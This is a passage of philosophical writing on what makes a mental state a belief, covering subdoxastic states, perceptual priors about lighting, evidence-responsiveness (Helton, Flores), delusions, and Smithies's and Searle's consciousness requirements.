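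Davies proposed that belief involves concepts and that subdoxastic states do not. He drew on Gareth Evans's generality constraint. If a person can think that the soup is cold and that the bus is late, she must also be able to think that the bus is cold, and even that the soup is late, because she can reuse each concept in a new thought. The states of her visual system are not linked to her thoughts in this way. Her visual system can register that a dot has a certain disparity even if she has no concept of disparity and cannot think about it. A vision scientist has the concept, but her visual system would work the same way without it.

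This would explain both of Stich's marks. A person can bring a content to mind only if she has the concepts it involves, and once she has them she can combine it with her other thoughts. Davies accepted that the states of some specialised system might happen to recombine as freely as thoughts do, but answered that they would still not recombine with the *person's* thoughts. That seems right, but it relies on the separation between the system and the rest of her thinking, which concepts were supposed to explain.

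Integration has also been disputed as a requirement for belief. Skidelsky reports several arguments by Mark Richard, one of which relies on Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens being the same man. A woman who does not know this may believe that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and that Clemens is asleep, without concluding that there will be trouble. Nobody would deny that both states are beliefs. They fail to combine because she represents the same man in two ways. Perhaps a stored rule similarly fails to combine with an opinion about Chomsky because the language system stores the rule in a different format.

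The two cases still differ. If someone tells the woman that Twain is Clemens, she immediately combines her two beliefs. If someone tells a speaker that *r* is a rule of her language, she can conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but she infers this from a new belief in *r*, and her stored rule need not play any part. This suggests that the stored rule is isolated by more than a difference of names.

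Richard also argued that one can link short inferential routes into long ones. The disparity state leads to the belief that a patch looks nearer, which, combined with other beliefs, can lead to almost any other. By this measure, the disparity state is as well connected as a belief. Stich can reply that he meant direct routes, but he would then have to say what counts as a single step.

Skidelsky accepts that people intuitively distinguish these kinds of state, but she concludes that none of the three marks provides a principled boundary between them. This need not undermine Stich's examples, because a stored rule and a linguist's belief in it are very different even if there are many grades between them. The lack of a sharp boundary matters more for in-between states such as the one that registers pupil size, which could count as a belief or not depending on where one puts the threshold.

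### Illusions that persist and assumptions that change

None of the three marks concerns evidence, so a state could be inaccessible to consciousness and poorly integrated and still change when the evidence does. A straight stick in a glass of water looks bent no matter how much one knows about refraction. Jenkin, in *Perceptual Learning and Reasons-Responsiveness*, uses this example to explain why philosophers have usually thought that perception does not respond to reasons. She argues that it does, but more slowly, through perceptual learning, a lasting change in how things look that comes from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* distinguishes this from learning a fact by looking. Someone who sees a cup on the table gains a belief about the cup, but her perception does not change in a lasting way.

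The assumption that light comes from above makes a patch with a bright top look like a bump. It works like one of Stich's stored rules in that it affects what people see, and therefore what they believe, but they do not normally think about it. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, found that letting people touch what they saw could shift the assumption. The training also affected how people judged the lightness of something that had not been used in the training.

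Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, looked at what drives the shift. Viewers saw four shaded discs with one eye and judged whether one of them curved outwards or inwards. Over 192 such judgements, with the shading turned to 24 different angles, the researchers worked out where each viewer assumed the light to be. In their model, the chance that she sees a disc as a bump depends on two directions:

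chance of seeing a bump = *p*(light from the bright side) ÷ [*p*(light from the bright side) + *p*(light from the dark side)]

This simple form leaves out any general tendency to see bumps. If a viewer assumes light is four times as likely to come from the bright side as from the dark side, she should see a bump 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, of the time.

During training, viewers could touch the discs through a robotic arm that pushed back against a finger. The arm made the discs feel as they would if the light came from 30 degrees to one side of the direction each viewer had assumed, so some apparent dents felt like bumps. One group could learn the discs' depth only by touch. Another group also saw the discs with both eyes throughout training, which showed them the true depth immediately. A later group had no touch but saw each disc's depth with both eyes from time to time, on the same schedule as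 the first group's touches. Everyone then took tests using one eye and no touch.

| What corrected the viewers | Did they first see the wrong shape? | Shift in the assumption on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Touch alone (11 people) | Yes | Significant |
| Touch, with depth visible throughout (11 people) | No | Not significant |
| Depth visible from time to time (10 people) | Yes | Significant |

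The viewers with the most information learned the least. Adams and colleagues attribute this to an "oops" factor, meaning that people learn when a first impression turns out to be wrong. Viewers who saw the true depth from the start had no wrong impression to correct.

These results partly support Jenkin's view. The assumption moved in the direction the evidence favoured, because of what the viewers felt or saw. But someone weighing evidence about the light should not have learned less because touch and sight agreed, since she could still have compared the shading with the true shape and worked out where the light was. Adams and colleagues note a parallel with "blocking", an effect in simple associative learning in which an established cue prevents learning about another. This makes the change look more like error correction than weighing evidence, although people also overlook evidence when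 they reason consciously.

The shift was still measurable in the week after training, even though the viewers had returned to a world where most light presumably came from above. Adams and colleagues think the viewers had probably learned something specific to the laboratory rather than ignored the light outside it. That would be reasonable, since the light did seem to come from a different place in the laboratory.

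The new assumption does not carry over to every visual task. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* (2007), Champion and Adams gave viewers similar training and found that it changed their assumption about light when they judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd item among many. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (2021) treats the assumptions behind lightness and shape as separate. If so, people may have several assumptions that light comes from above, each used for a different task, which is how Stich described subdoxastic states.

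Experience outside the laboratory may have a similar effect. Skog, Meese and colleagues (2024), in *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, compared six novices with six surveyors who make maps from aerial photographs at Britain's Ordnance Survey. The photographs have north at the top, and the sun in Britain shines mostly from the south, so the surveyors spend years looking at scenes lit from the bottom of the picture. Each person judged 10,000 times whether a heavily obscured picture showed a hedge or a ditch. The researchers then subtracted the random specks that had led a person to answer "ditch" from those that had led them to answer "hedge", which gave a picture of what that person was looking for. The surveyors were less inclined than the novices to assume that light came from above. The study cannot establish that the job caused this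 difference, because each group had only six people and the surveyors weren't tested before they started the job, but the result fits the training experiments.

In a University of Southampton project description, the researchers describe plans to "train people to believe" that light comes from the side or from below. But the viewers needed only to find out repeatedly that a disc was not the shape it had seemed, which did not require them to hold any opinion about the light.

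The light assumption therefore shows *unreflective* responsiveness. It adjusts to evidence, but there is no sign that the viewer, or anything in her visual system, represents a touch *as* evidence about where the light is. It also responds to a narrow range of evidence. Knowing about refraction does not make the stick look straight, and telling a viewer that the lamp is on the floor would probably not change how the discs look the way hours of touching did. Helton's condition covers any strong evidence the believer has, so it would exclude the assumption. A weaker condition that requires only some rational change over time might include it. A philosopher who accepts the weaker condition but does not want to count the assumption as a belief would have to appeal to something else, such as its poor integration with the rest of what the viewer thinks.

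## The requirement that belief respond to reasons

Philosophers have proposed versions of the requirement that beliefs respond to reasons, ranging from very weak to very strong. Whether a state such as the assumption about light meets the requirement depends on the version.

### From changing with evidence to recognising it

The weakest version of the requirement is only that a belief change with the evidence. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, adopts Frank Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to maps by which people steer. A good map shows the rock fall that has blocked the path, and genuine beliefs similarly update with new evidence. Levy does not say how readily they must update, and he expects many genuine beliefs to respond less than everyday ones because these less responsive beliefs have vague or complicated content.

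But a state can change when evidence arrives without changing rationally. Suppose a man who believes there are no extraterrestrials reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one. The shock makes him fall off his chair, and by coincidence the blow to his head wipes out the belief. Helton, who gives this example, denies that he has revised his belief rationally. She and Carolina Flores both hold that belief requires the *ability* to revise rationally.

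Flores excludes attitudes that change only through association, because association builds up over many experiences, while a single piece of evidence can end a belief. This would probably exclude the assumption about light. But association is hard to distinguish from reasoning, since a complex enough associative system might do everything that reasoning does. A commenter made this point about an early version of Helton's paper, and she agreed that calling a process associative did not help much. She suggested that a belief must be able to change in response to information the person has, not just information in some mechanism inside the person.

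A more demanding version requires a strong inclination to follow the evidence. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, attributes this version to Jonathan Adler, Tamar Gendler and David Velleman, among others. She adds that the interpretationism of Davidson and Dennett implies some disposition to revise, but it is unclear how strong a disposition. Requiring a strong inclination is a problem because people often keep their beliefs despite evidence against them. If they also believe by default whatever they entertain, as Eric Mandelbaum argues, very few human states may qualify as beliefs.

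The most intellectually demanding version requires the subject to recognise reasons *as* reasons. Conor McHugh proposes a similar condition for being responsible for a belief, though not for having one. He requires the believer to recognise the reasons she has, and react as she takes them to recommend, often enough. Davidson came closer to requiring recognition for belief itself, since he held that a believer must have the concept of belief. Recognising a reason differs from being more strongly inclined to respond to it, because someone can see that the evidence is against her and still not change her mind.

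### Helton's argument from obligation

Philosophers often treat it as obvious that beliefs must respond to evidence. Helton argues for it as follows:

1. If a person believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, rationality obliges her to revise the belief.
2. If rationality obliges her to revise a state, she is able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
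3. So if a person believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, she is able to revise the belief with the mechanisms and skills she already has.

Revising a belief means holding it less strongly, suspending it or giving it up. Other obligations can outweigh the obligation in step 1. A parent who sees footage of her daughter shoplifting may have a moral duty to believe the girl's denial, but she still has a rational obligation to revise. Helton also counts undercutting evidence as a reason to revise. Someone who thinks she sees a bison in the distance has reason to revise if she learns that she can't trust her eyesight, even though this is no evidence that the bison is absent.

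Helton argues that people can have obligations about their beliefs even though they can't choose what to believe the way they choose to raise a hand. People are able to do many things that they don't do at will, such as fall asleep or understand speech. They also seem to have obligations about feelings. Someone who hurts a friend should feel remorse, not just act remorseful, whether or not she can control the feeling.

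Helton supports step 2 with examples of people who lack a skill. A fluent reader of Mandarin may be obligated to correct her view of what a text means after looking at its Mandarin translation, but someone who knows no Mandarin is not. The two might differ only because the fluent reader has evidence that the other person lacks. So Helton adds the case of someone in the middle of a long mathematical proof who has all the evidence she needs but can't draw the conclusion because she is at the limit of what her mind can process. Helton thinks this person has no obligation to draw it.

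Sharon Ryan had objected to the principle with the case of a man so fond of a friend that he cannot accept overwhelming evidence that she stole from him. Ryan thinks he ought to accept it anyway. Helton agrees, but says his affection is a mental state, not a mechanism or skill. If he would change his mind once the affection faded, he has the ability Helton requires. If he would not, because he lacks the mechanisms, Helton thinks he has no obligation to revise his view and that it isn't a belief.

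This style of argument can seem to prove too much, because a parallel argument would lead to the conclusion that people have no beliefs. Its first premise is that people ought to form their beliefs on good evidence. By the same principle, they must be able to do so, but perhaps they are not if they automatically believe whatever they entertain. Helton rejects the first premise. She says that a proposed norm that would leave humans without beliefs is only a "pseudo-norm".

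Helton thinks the norm of revision is safe because people can revise a wide range of their views. She describes an experiment by Schwind and colleagues in which people chose one argument to read from eight about using medicine to improve mental, artistic or athletic ability. They tended to pick an argument for their own side, and their views hardly changed. People whom the researchers encouraged to read an opposing argument moderated their views.

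Helton's defence therefore relies on psychology as well as norms. Neil Van Leeuwen, who largely shares her conclusion, compares her argument to inferring that a dog can come when called because it ought to, without first checking whether it can hear. Helton replies that she does check the psychological facts, and she would give up her view if few human states turned out to be revisable. She calls her argument a strong but not decisive reason for the view.

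Helton's examples fit just as well with a weaker norm, that people should revise the beliefs they are *able* to revise. Someone who expects fruit on the table and finds the bowl empty should revise her belief, but she is also able to. On the weaker norm, an unrevisable belief would be a defect in the believer's mind but not a failure to meet an obligation. Helton almost allows for this when she says that giving up an unrevisable view might be rationally better without being rationally required. Her main reply is that the category of belief would lose its theoretical interest if some beliefs were exempt from the norm, so her argument depends on what the category is for.

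### Flores's argument from the use of the concept

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, starts by asking what people need the concept of belief for. She takes her method from Edward Craig, who proposed that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to identify good informants. Inspired by Wilfrid Sellars's idea of a "space of reasons", she hypothesises that the concept of belief serves partly to pick out attitudes open to rational engagement. For example, if a neighbour thinks that a bridge is safe, showing him the inspection report engages with his belief rationally because it gives him evidence about the bridge, while bullying him does not.

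If calling an attitude a belief assures other people that evidence is a real way to influence it, evidence must be able to change it, and not only in freak situations. But many ordinary beliefs are too hard to shift for anyone to change them at any time by offering evidence. Flores concludes that a believer must have the *capacity* to respond to evidence by rationally updating the belief, though distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep the belief can mask this capacity.

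The condition separates beliefs from imaginings. A teacher marking papers in her flat may imagine that she is on a tropical holiday. Her beliefs about where she is follow the evidence of her senses, so nothing is masking her capacity to respond to that evidence. Since she continues to imagine the holiday anyway, the imagining is not a belief on Flores's test.

Flores and Helton arrive at very similar conditions, but Flores rejects the first step of Helton's argument. She thinks that many animals have beliefs and that it makes no sense to say that an animal *ought* to revise them. Such claims plausibly apply only to those one could fairly praise or blame. Flores says instead that every belief can be assessed by how well it follows the evidence, much as a heart can be assessed by how well it pumps. If she is right, Helton's argument applies at most to believers who can have obligations, so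 it cannot establish what all beliefs are like.

One objection to Flores is that people use the concept of belief mainly to explain and predict behaviour. She agrees that this is one of its uses, but replies that desires explain behaviour too, so her opponent must say what is distinctive about the role of beliefs. The opponent can answer that beliefs represent how things are, while desires represent how the person wants them to be. This does not distinguish beliefs from imaginings, which also represent things as being a certain way, but it shows that an account of belief can distinguish beliefs from desires without mentioning evidence.

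A concept with several uses may also apply to things that serve only some of them. Flores mentions that responsiveness to evidence could be part of the *prototype* of belief instead of a strict requirement, much as flying is typical of birds although penguins don't fly. She prefers the strict requirement but is open to this alternative, which would preserve most of what her argument supports.

### Clinical delusions

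People with the Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and people with the Cotard delusion are convinced that they are dead. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions partly by their resistance to conflicting evidence, so delusions seem to be a good test of whether belief must respond to reasons.

Some philosophers conclude that delusions are not beliefs, but perhaps imaginings. Flores (2021) explains in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* that Lisa Bortolotti instead holds that delusions are beliefs and do not respond to evidence, and concludes that belief cannot require responsiveness. It is natural to count delusions as beliefs, because no sharp line separates them from ordinary stubborn convictions and they help to explain what patients do. In one review of 260 people with the Capgras delusion, 18% had attacked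 a partner they took for an impostor.

Both sides assume that patients can't respond rationally to evidence against their delusions. Flores denies this, pointing first to how patients deal with such evidence. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang recalls that while she had the Cotard delusion, she came to avoid evidence that she was alive. It is hard to see why she would avoid evidence that could have no effect on her. Andy Egan suggested to Flores that patients might fear discovering that the evidence doesn't change their minds. Flores finds this less plausible, partly because patients describe a different fear. Robert Chapman, who recovered from grandiose and paranoid delusions, wrote that he had been afraid of seeing his ideas deflated.

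Some patients also understand how the evidence bears on their claims. One who claimed to have two families admitted that such a story would be extremely hard to believe if someone else told it. Flores takes this as a sign of the capacity to revise, arguing that people use the same capacity to judge a response to evidence as to produce one. But this patient only judged the response and didn't produce it, so the case is better evidence that a person can recognise reasons without being inclined to follow them.

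Recoveries from delusion are stronger evidence. A patient known as LU, who thought that she was dead, told her examiners she had known her grandmother was dead because her grandmother's eyes were closed and she was not moving. LU accepted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less sure that she was dead. Within a week her delusion seemed to have gone. This one case cannot show that the conversation caused her recovery, but there is broader evidence from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists help patients examine whether their delusions fit the evidence. Reviews of many trials have found that it works, though Flores notes that most of the effects are small to medium and that it fails entirely in many cases. She argues that the patients it helps must already have had the capacity to respond to evidence, since a few sessions are unlikely to deeply change how a mind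 is built. This is plausible for patients who improved by weighing evidence, but it does not show that patients who did not improve have the same capacity.

Flores proposes that three kinds of mask keep delusions in place:

- **Strange experiences.** People with the Capgras delusion can still recognise faces, but they lack the feeling that normally comes with seeing someone they love. Brain damage keeps this experience coming back, so the delusion seems to gain support each time they look.
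- **Motives.** A delusion may be pleasant, and to give it up is to admit that something has gone badly wrong with one's mind.
- **Reasoning biases.** In studies by Todd Woodward and colleagues, people with schizophrenia adjusted their strongly held beliefs less than others did in the face of contrary evidence, even on topics unrelated to any delusion. Flores suggests that they find a wider range of alternative explanations plausible, so the evidence looks weaker to them.

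There is some evidence that people can still revise a belief despite a mask of the first kind. After a stroke, a man paralysed on his left side no longer believed that he could walk, but he sometimes still felt that he could get up and walk, and had to tell himself that he couldn't.

Delusions are therefore not a clear counterexample, though Bortolotti needs only one delusion that is a belief and that the patient has no capacity to revise. Flores concedes that her argument that *all* delusions are responsive is inductive, and she leaves it to her opponents to find an exception. An exception would be hard to prove, because a patient who never improves may look the same whether the capacity to revise the delusion is masked or missing.

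### A conviction that nothing could change

To avoid this uncertainty, Helton imagines a woman called Sheryl who learns from excellent evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this view, though she can still revise her others. Her friends tell her the market has moved to Sundays, and she comes across it by accident one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. She tells anyone who asks that the market is on Fridays, and she reasons from this as she would from any belief.

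Helton and Flores both deny that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays. Helton admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that states other than belief can do what Sheryl's state does. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student can reason from the supposition that a triangle has four sides. A self-deceived man may sincerely say that his husband is faithful while believing that he isn't.

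None of these states does everything that Sheryl's does, so Helton turns to Carolyn, a teenager in the novel *Uncle Vampire*. Carolyn sincerely says that her uncle is a vampire, and she acts on the idea and reasons from it in many situations. In fact, he regularly molests her, and the fantasy helps her cope. Helton thinks it is more natural to call this a far-reaching pretence than a belief, because Carolyn believes that her uncle is a molester, and this belief sustains the fantasy.

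This makes Carolyn a poor comparison for Sheryl. Carolyn has another view of her uncle, which the fantasy protects her from, but Sheryl has no other view about the market. If she is only pretending or supposing that it is on Fridays, she has no belief about which day it is on, even though she answers without hesitation when asked and plans her week around that answer.

Denying that Sheryl has a belief also has the odd result that she stops believing the market is on Fridays as soon as the lesion occurs, although she goes on speaking, acting and reasoning exactly as before until she first meets contrary evidence. This follows from Helton's reply to Michael Bishop, who asked about someone with the same lesion who happens never to meet any evidence against her view. Helton said that this person does not have the belief either, just as a glass can be breakable even if nobody ever strikes it.

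Bishop also imagined a gambler who bets on two propositions he believes and on a third, which he sees follows from them. The third is so complex that he cannot revise it, so on Helton's view he believes only the first two. Yet he seems to bet on all three for the same kind of reason. Helton answered that the gambler *accepts* all three and that acceptance explains his bets. She then agreed that beliefs guide action because they are acceptances, not because they are beliefs. This is a serious drawback, because one of the main uses of the word "belief" is to explain what people do.

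Flores sees the appeal of calling convictions like Sheryl's beliefs, but thinks this would wrongly suggest that one could reason with the person about them. A speaker could easily prevent that misunderstanding by saying, "She believes it's on Fridays, and nothing will change her mind." Flores suggests that such a conviction may instead resemble a fixed assumption in perception, and cites work on where people assume light comes from. But training by touch can shift that assumption, so it is a poor model for something unrevisable.

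If convictions like Sheryl's occur only in thought experiments, excluding them from the category of belief makes little practical difference. Her case still counts against the claim that revisability is part of what belief is, because the main reason to deny that she has a belief is the principle her case is meant to test.

### Belief as a psychological kind

Mandelbaum and his colleagues treat belief as a psychological kind whose nature research has to discover, as scientists might investigate the nature of gold. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest looking to the science of belief, so there is no need to ask what people use the concept for. If research finds beliefs that respond poorly to evidence, philosophers should not define belief in a way that excludes them.

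On their account, people believe things automatically and reject them only in a separate step. Levy explains that this step takes effort, and that people often lack the time or mental resources for it. They also avoid the step when it would threaten their sense of themselves as good and rational. Mandelbaum and colleagues attribute this self-protection to what they call a psychological immune system. Flores notes the related claim that people sometimes become *more* confident in a belief after receiving evidence against it.

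These findings are a serious problem for the view that belief requires a strong inclination to follow the evidence, but much less of a problem for the view that it requires only an ability to do so. Helton's condition does not restrict how people form beliefs, and if rejecting a belief takes effort, people must sometimes manage to do it. Flores can say that the psychological immune system masks the capacity to respond to evidence. In her model of belief revision, this capacity is always present, but motives, emotions and outside factors such as social ties interfere with it.

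Flores describes the capacity to follow evidence as basic and self-protection as interference. But if both operate regularly, one could equally say that people have a capacity to protect their beliefs and that strong evidence sometimes overcomes it. Levy thinks the immune-system account could easily be restated in Bayesian terms, which suggests that the same behaviour can be described in more than one way. To support this description, Flores would need evidence about how the mind revises beliefs, as well as evidence that people sometimes revise them.

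The two approaches differ most over cases like Sheryl's. Suppose neuroscientists found that her mind stored her views about the market and the library's opening hours in the same way, and used both in the same way when she planned. A psychologist would have good reason to put them in one category and cite the lesion to explain why she can revise only one. Biological categories often include defective members, such as hearts that can no longer pump. Helton recognises a similar option for belief, on which all beliefs aim at truth but the unrevisable ones are "highly deviant beliefs" that are badly equipped to reach it.

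Flores replies that the concept of belief has purposes other than scientific explanation. People also talk about beliefs when they assess one another's views and try to change them. This is a good reason to keep track of which attitudes can respond to evidence. It is a weaker reason to think that all beliefs can, because the states that work alike in a mind may not be exactly the states that are open to persuasion. For explaining how minds work, it seems better to treat responsiveness to evidence as typical of belief and leave open whether every belief has it.

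### Whether masking can be tested

On Flores's account, an attitude is not a belief if it fails to update rationally in suitable conditions when nothing is masking the capacity to update. To apply this test, researchers need a way to identify masks other than the failure to update. Otherwise, anything that prevents revision could be called a mask, and no amount of stubbornness would count against the claim that someone has the capacity.

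Researchers can sometimes name a likely mask in advance, remove it, and see whether evidence then has an effect it lacked before. The experiment on medical enhancement roughly fits this pattern, because people who tended to choose friendly arguments moderated their views when the experimenters steered them towards opposing ones. Flores also cites a treatment that trains patients to notice their own reasoning biases. It reduces delusions, as one would expect if the biases were masks. A stricter experiment would remove the suspected mask in two groups and give contrary evidence to only one of them. This would help rule out that people drop a conviction simply because they feel less anxious or less invested in it.

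Failure is harder to interpret, because if a patient keeps her delusion after the training, a motive or a strange experience may still be masking her capacity. Helton also points out practical and ethical obstacles to testing convictions that depend on emotion. Nobody can switch off a parent's love to see whether she would then accept that her daughter steals. If she would, her love was masking a capacity. But her faith in her daughter may depend so heavily on that love that it lacks the capacity altogether, in which case Helton would not count it as a belief.

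The time allowed for revision matters too. Bishop imagined a sportswriter who holds a mistaken mathematical view that she could correct in 20 seconds, in three hours, or only by giving up everything she cares about for ten years. Helton accepts even very slow revision as meeting her condition, and grants that in some cases there may be no fact about whether a state is a belief. This protects her view from many counterexamples, but an afternoon's experiment could then almost never show that a state fails the condition.

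Even unlimited time would not settle whether Sheryl's capacity is missing or masked. If a surgeon repaired her lesion, she could change her mind about the market, so one could say that the lesion had masked her capacity. Helton would say that Sheryl had lost it, because the relevant ability depends on the mechanisms she has now. Yet the brain damage behind many cases of the Capgras delusion also persists, and Flores treats the experience it causes as a mask. The difference may be that this damage gives patients misleading experiences but leaves them able to weigh evidence, whereas Sheryl's lesion removes her ability to weigh evidence about the market. To tell these cases apart in a real patient, researchers would need to know which mechanisms revise beliefs and which of them the damage had affected.

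## The requirement that belief be open to consciousness

Some philosophers would deny that a state is a belief unless its content can come to mind in a conscious judgement, even if the state follows the evidence perfectly. They allow that a person can have a belief without being conscious of it at the time. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that her sister lives in Leeds, and she meets the requirement because she would think so if someone woke her and asked.

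Declan Smithies defends the view that belief must be open to consciousness in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*. In a 2019 blog post on the book, he writes that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when one considers the question. He takes a judgement to be an experience. Judging that it is raining feels different from judging that it is snowing, and from wondering whether it is raining. This definition does not mention behaviour, so on his account Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers could have beliefs. These imaginary creatures, which Smithies discusses in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, are rooted to the ground and think about the weather but cannot act.

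### Smithies's argument from rationality

Smithies argues for the requirement in four steps:

1. Norms of rationality apply to beliefs but not to subdoxastic states, such as stored rules of grammar.
2. Some difference that is not itself a matter of norms must explain this.
3. Inferential integration does not explain it.
4. A disposition to cause conscious judgements does.

The first step is only that it makes sense to ask whether people reason well. A linguist would be irrational if she believed both that a rule *r* is true and that it is false, but she is not irrational if she believes that *r* is false while her own language system stores *r*. Smithies also thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a visual system was reasonable to work out depth from two retinal images. Jenkin would dispute this, since she holds that perception responds to reasons through slow learning.

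A tempting explanation of the difference is that beliefs belong to the person and subdoxastic states to her parts. Smithies replies, following José Bermúdez, that something must make a state the person's own, and that this further feature would then be the real explanation. Integration is a better candidate. To test it, he varies Stich's example of a woman who believes that if *r* is correct, Chomsky is mistaken:

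- **Access without integration.** The woman would judge that *r* is correct if she considered it, but she is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational, because what she would judge true commits her to the conclusion. He counts any state that commits her in this way as a belief.
- **Integration without access.** The woman is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but she would not judge that *r* is correct, however long she considered it. Smithies finds this irrational too, because she should not draw the conclusion on the strength of something she would not judge true. The state gives her no commitment to draw it, so he denies that it is a belief.

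He concludes that rational commitment goes with conscious access and not with integration.

But a state doesn't count as a belief just because it causes some conscious experience. Martin Davies imagined stored information about grammar that gives a person itches or tickles, which would hardly make it a belief. Smithies therefore requires that a belief's disposition to cause conscious judgements be what makes it the state it is. A stored grammatical rule doesn't meet this requirement, because its role in processing speech is part of what makes it the state it is.

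The two cases may show less than Smithies thinks. In each, what the woman would judge does not fit what she would infer, and this is enough to make her seem irrational. Smithies blames the inference both times, but someone who thinks integration makes a state a belief could blame the judgement instead. On that reading, the second woman believes *r*, and her fault is failing to recognise it when she considers the matter.

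### Malmgren's objections

Malmgren objects to the third step, arguing that Smithies says too little about these women for us to know whether they are possible. Smithies claims only that one can conceive of them without contradiction. But the most charitable reading of Stich's view takes it as a claim about what beliefs are, and such a claim can be true even if people can coherently imagine it being false. Gold, for example, is an element, although someone who knows no chemistry could imagine it as a mixture.

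Smithies also appeals to people with the Capgras delusion, who can bring the delusion to mind as a conscious judgement but tend not to connect it with their other beliefs. Malmgren replies that a state can be integrated even if something masks its usual effects, and that the delusion very plausibly results from damage that interferes with normal inference.

Possible interference also complicates the case of the first woman. If something is blocking her inference, her failure to draw it may well be irrational, but then her state is integrated after all and the case does not separate access from integration. If her state is instead isolated because human minds are built that way, as stored grammar is, Malmgren finds it much less clear that the woman is irrational. Malmgren doubts that rationality ever demands something people could do only by substantially rebuilding their minds. Helton relies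 on a similar principle when she argues that people must be able to revise what they ought to revise.

Malmgren also points out that integration is causal. It concerns which states tend to combine, whereas a norm concerns which combinations are rational. A state could combine freely with others without being subject to any norm, and an isolated state could happen to fit perfectly with a person's beliefs. Smithies needs to explain how his verdicts about the women's inferences show what makes a state subject to norms.

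The fourth step reduces belief to the disposition to judge. Malmgren finds it very implausible that someone could believe something without any tendency to reconsider it in light of evidence, at least when nothing interferes. She is drawn to the view that some dispositions are essential to belief and that a believer must also have enough of the others that usually go with it.

Malmgren also finds no experience of judging in her own mind. A judgement may bring surprise, relief or a feeling of confidence, but as far as she can tell, nothing remains once she sets these aside. Smithies compares two people who entertain the same proposition, one of whom judges it true while the other suspends judgement. He thinks their experiences differ, and that sensory images do not account for the difference. Malmgren grants that there may be a difference but attributes it to the feelings that accompany the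 judgement. Introspection seems unlikely to settle this, because Smithies reports an experience that Malmgren cannot find.

Smithies argues that experience matters to rationality because a belief is rational only if it would survive careful reflection, and people can reflect only on what introspection reveals. A belief can therefore justify another belief only if it also justifies the person in thinking that she has it. If a state hidden from introspection could justify beliefs about the world, a person could be justified in believing something of the form "It is raining, and I have no justification for believing that it is raining." Smithies calls such combinations abominable and denies that anyone could be justified in believing them.

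On Smithies's account, having a belief is itself a reason to think one has it. Malmgren does not see why a disposition should be such a reason. She is disposed to fall over if shot in the head, but that gives her no reason to believe she has this disposition. Smithies says beliefs are different because they are dispositions to have certain experiences. Yet he also says a person can know what she believes when she is not judging anything, so it is unclear what the experience contributes.

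Malmgren proposes that an attitude is open to rational assessment if it meets two conditions. The person who has the attitude must be able to reach it by introspection and self-reflection, though Malmgren does not take this to mean that it must be a disposition to have experiences. The attitude must also be under her direct deliberative control, so that thinking a question through can end in the attitude without any further step. For example, someone who wonders whether a shop is open and notices the dark windows may thereby come to believe that it is shut. She cannot change her visual system's assumption about light in this way. The proposal connects the two strict requirements, because an attitude that deliberation can change directly can respond to reasons.

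### Unconscious duplicates

A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary being that works just like a conscious person but has no experiences. Smithies concludes that such a being would have no beliefs, and he calls its belief-like states "z-liefs". Suppose a doctor's zombie duplicate reads a blood test, changes its diagnosis and gives its reasons. On Smithies's view, it does not believe the new diagnosis, and it was neither reasonable nor unreasonable to adopt it.

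He does allow that these states represent things, because people have representations that guide action without contributing to experience. In the Titchener illusion, a coin looks the wrong size, but people who reach for it open their fingers to the right width. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale hypothesize that a separate part of the visual system controls the grip. All of the duplicate's states would be like the one that controls the grip.

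Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can count the duplicate as a believer. Ned Block accepts that a functional account may fail for experience but recommends keeping it for thought. He thinks that Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, has beliefs because Data's states play the right part in producing his behaviour, but he leaves open whether Data is conscious. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers suggested that removing experience from the concept of belief would leave "pseudobelief", which would explain most of what belief explains. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a believer needs enough of the usual dispositions, so on his view the duplicate would presumably be an in-between case.

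Smithies does not object to a second concept of belief that covers the duplicate. He insists only that experience distinguishes the states that are subject to rational norms. Without using the word "belief", the two sides can still ask whether the duplicate doctor could be unreasonable, so their disagreement is not just about the word.

Flores's account of what the concept is for suggests that it could. If a colleague showed the duplicate a second blood test, it would reconsider for the same reasons as the doctor, and it would respond to an argument just as she would. Smithies could reply that this only looks like reasoning, but since the duplicate weighs all the evidence that the doctor weighs, his case depends on the claim that reflection without experience is not really reflection.

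### Searle's connection principle

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued that all unconscious mental states with content, not only beliefs, must be accessible in principle to consciousness. He called this the Connection Principle. His argument relies on what he calls aspectual shape, meaning that mental states represent things under some aspects and not others. For example, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man.

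Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, reconstructs the reasoning. In outline, it runs:

1. All mental states with content have an aspectual shape.
2. Facts about behaviour and the brain do not amount to an aspectual shape.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing is there except processes in the brain.
4. Unconscious mental states nevertheless have aspectual shapes.
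5. They must owe these shapes to a relation to something else, and the only candidate is that they could become conscious thoughts or experiences.

If the principle is true, stored grammar and binocular disparity are not mental states, because they can never become conscious. Searle would cite brain mechanisms and their functions to explain what these states seem to explain. This is close to Ludwig and Munroe's view that nothing in the visual system literally makes inferences. Smithies rejects the principle for the same reason that he accepts that the duplicate has representations. He thinks the state that guides the fingers to the coin has content but no suitable link to experience.

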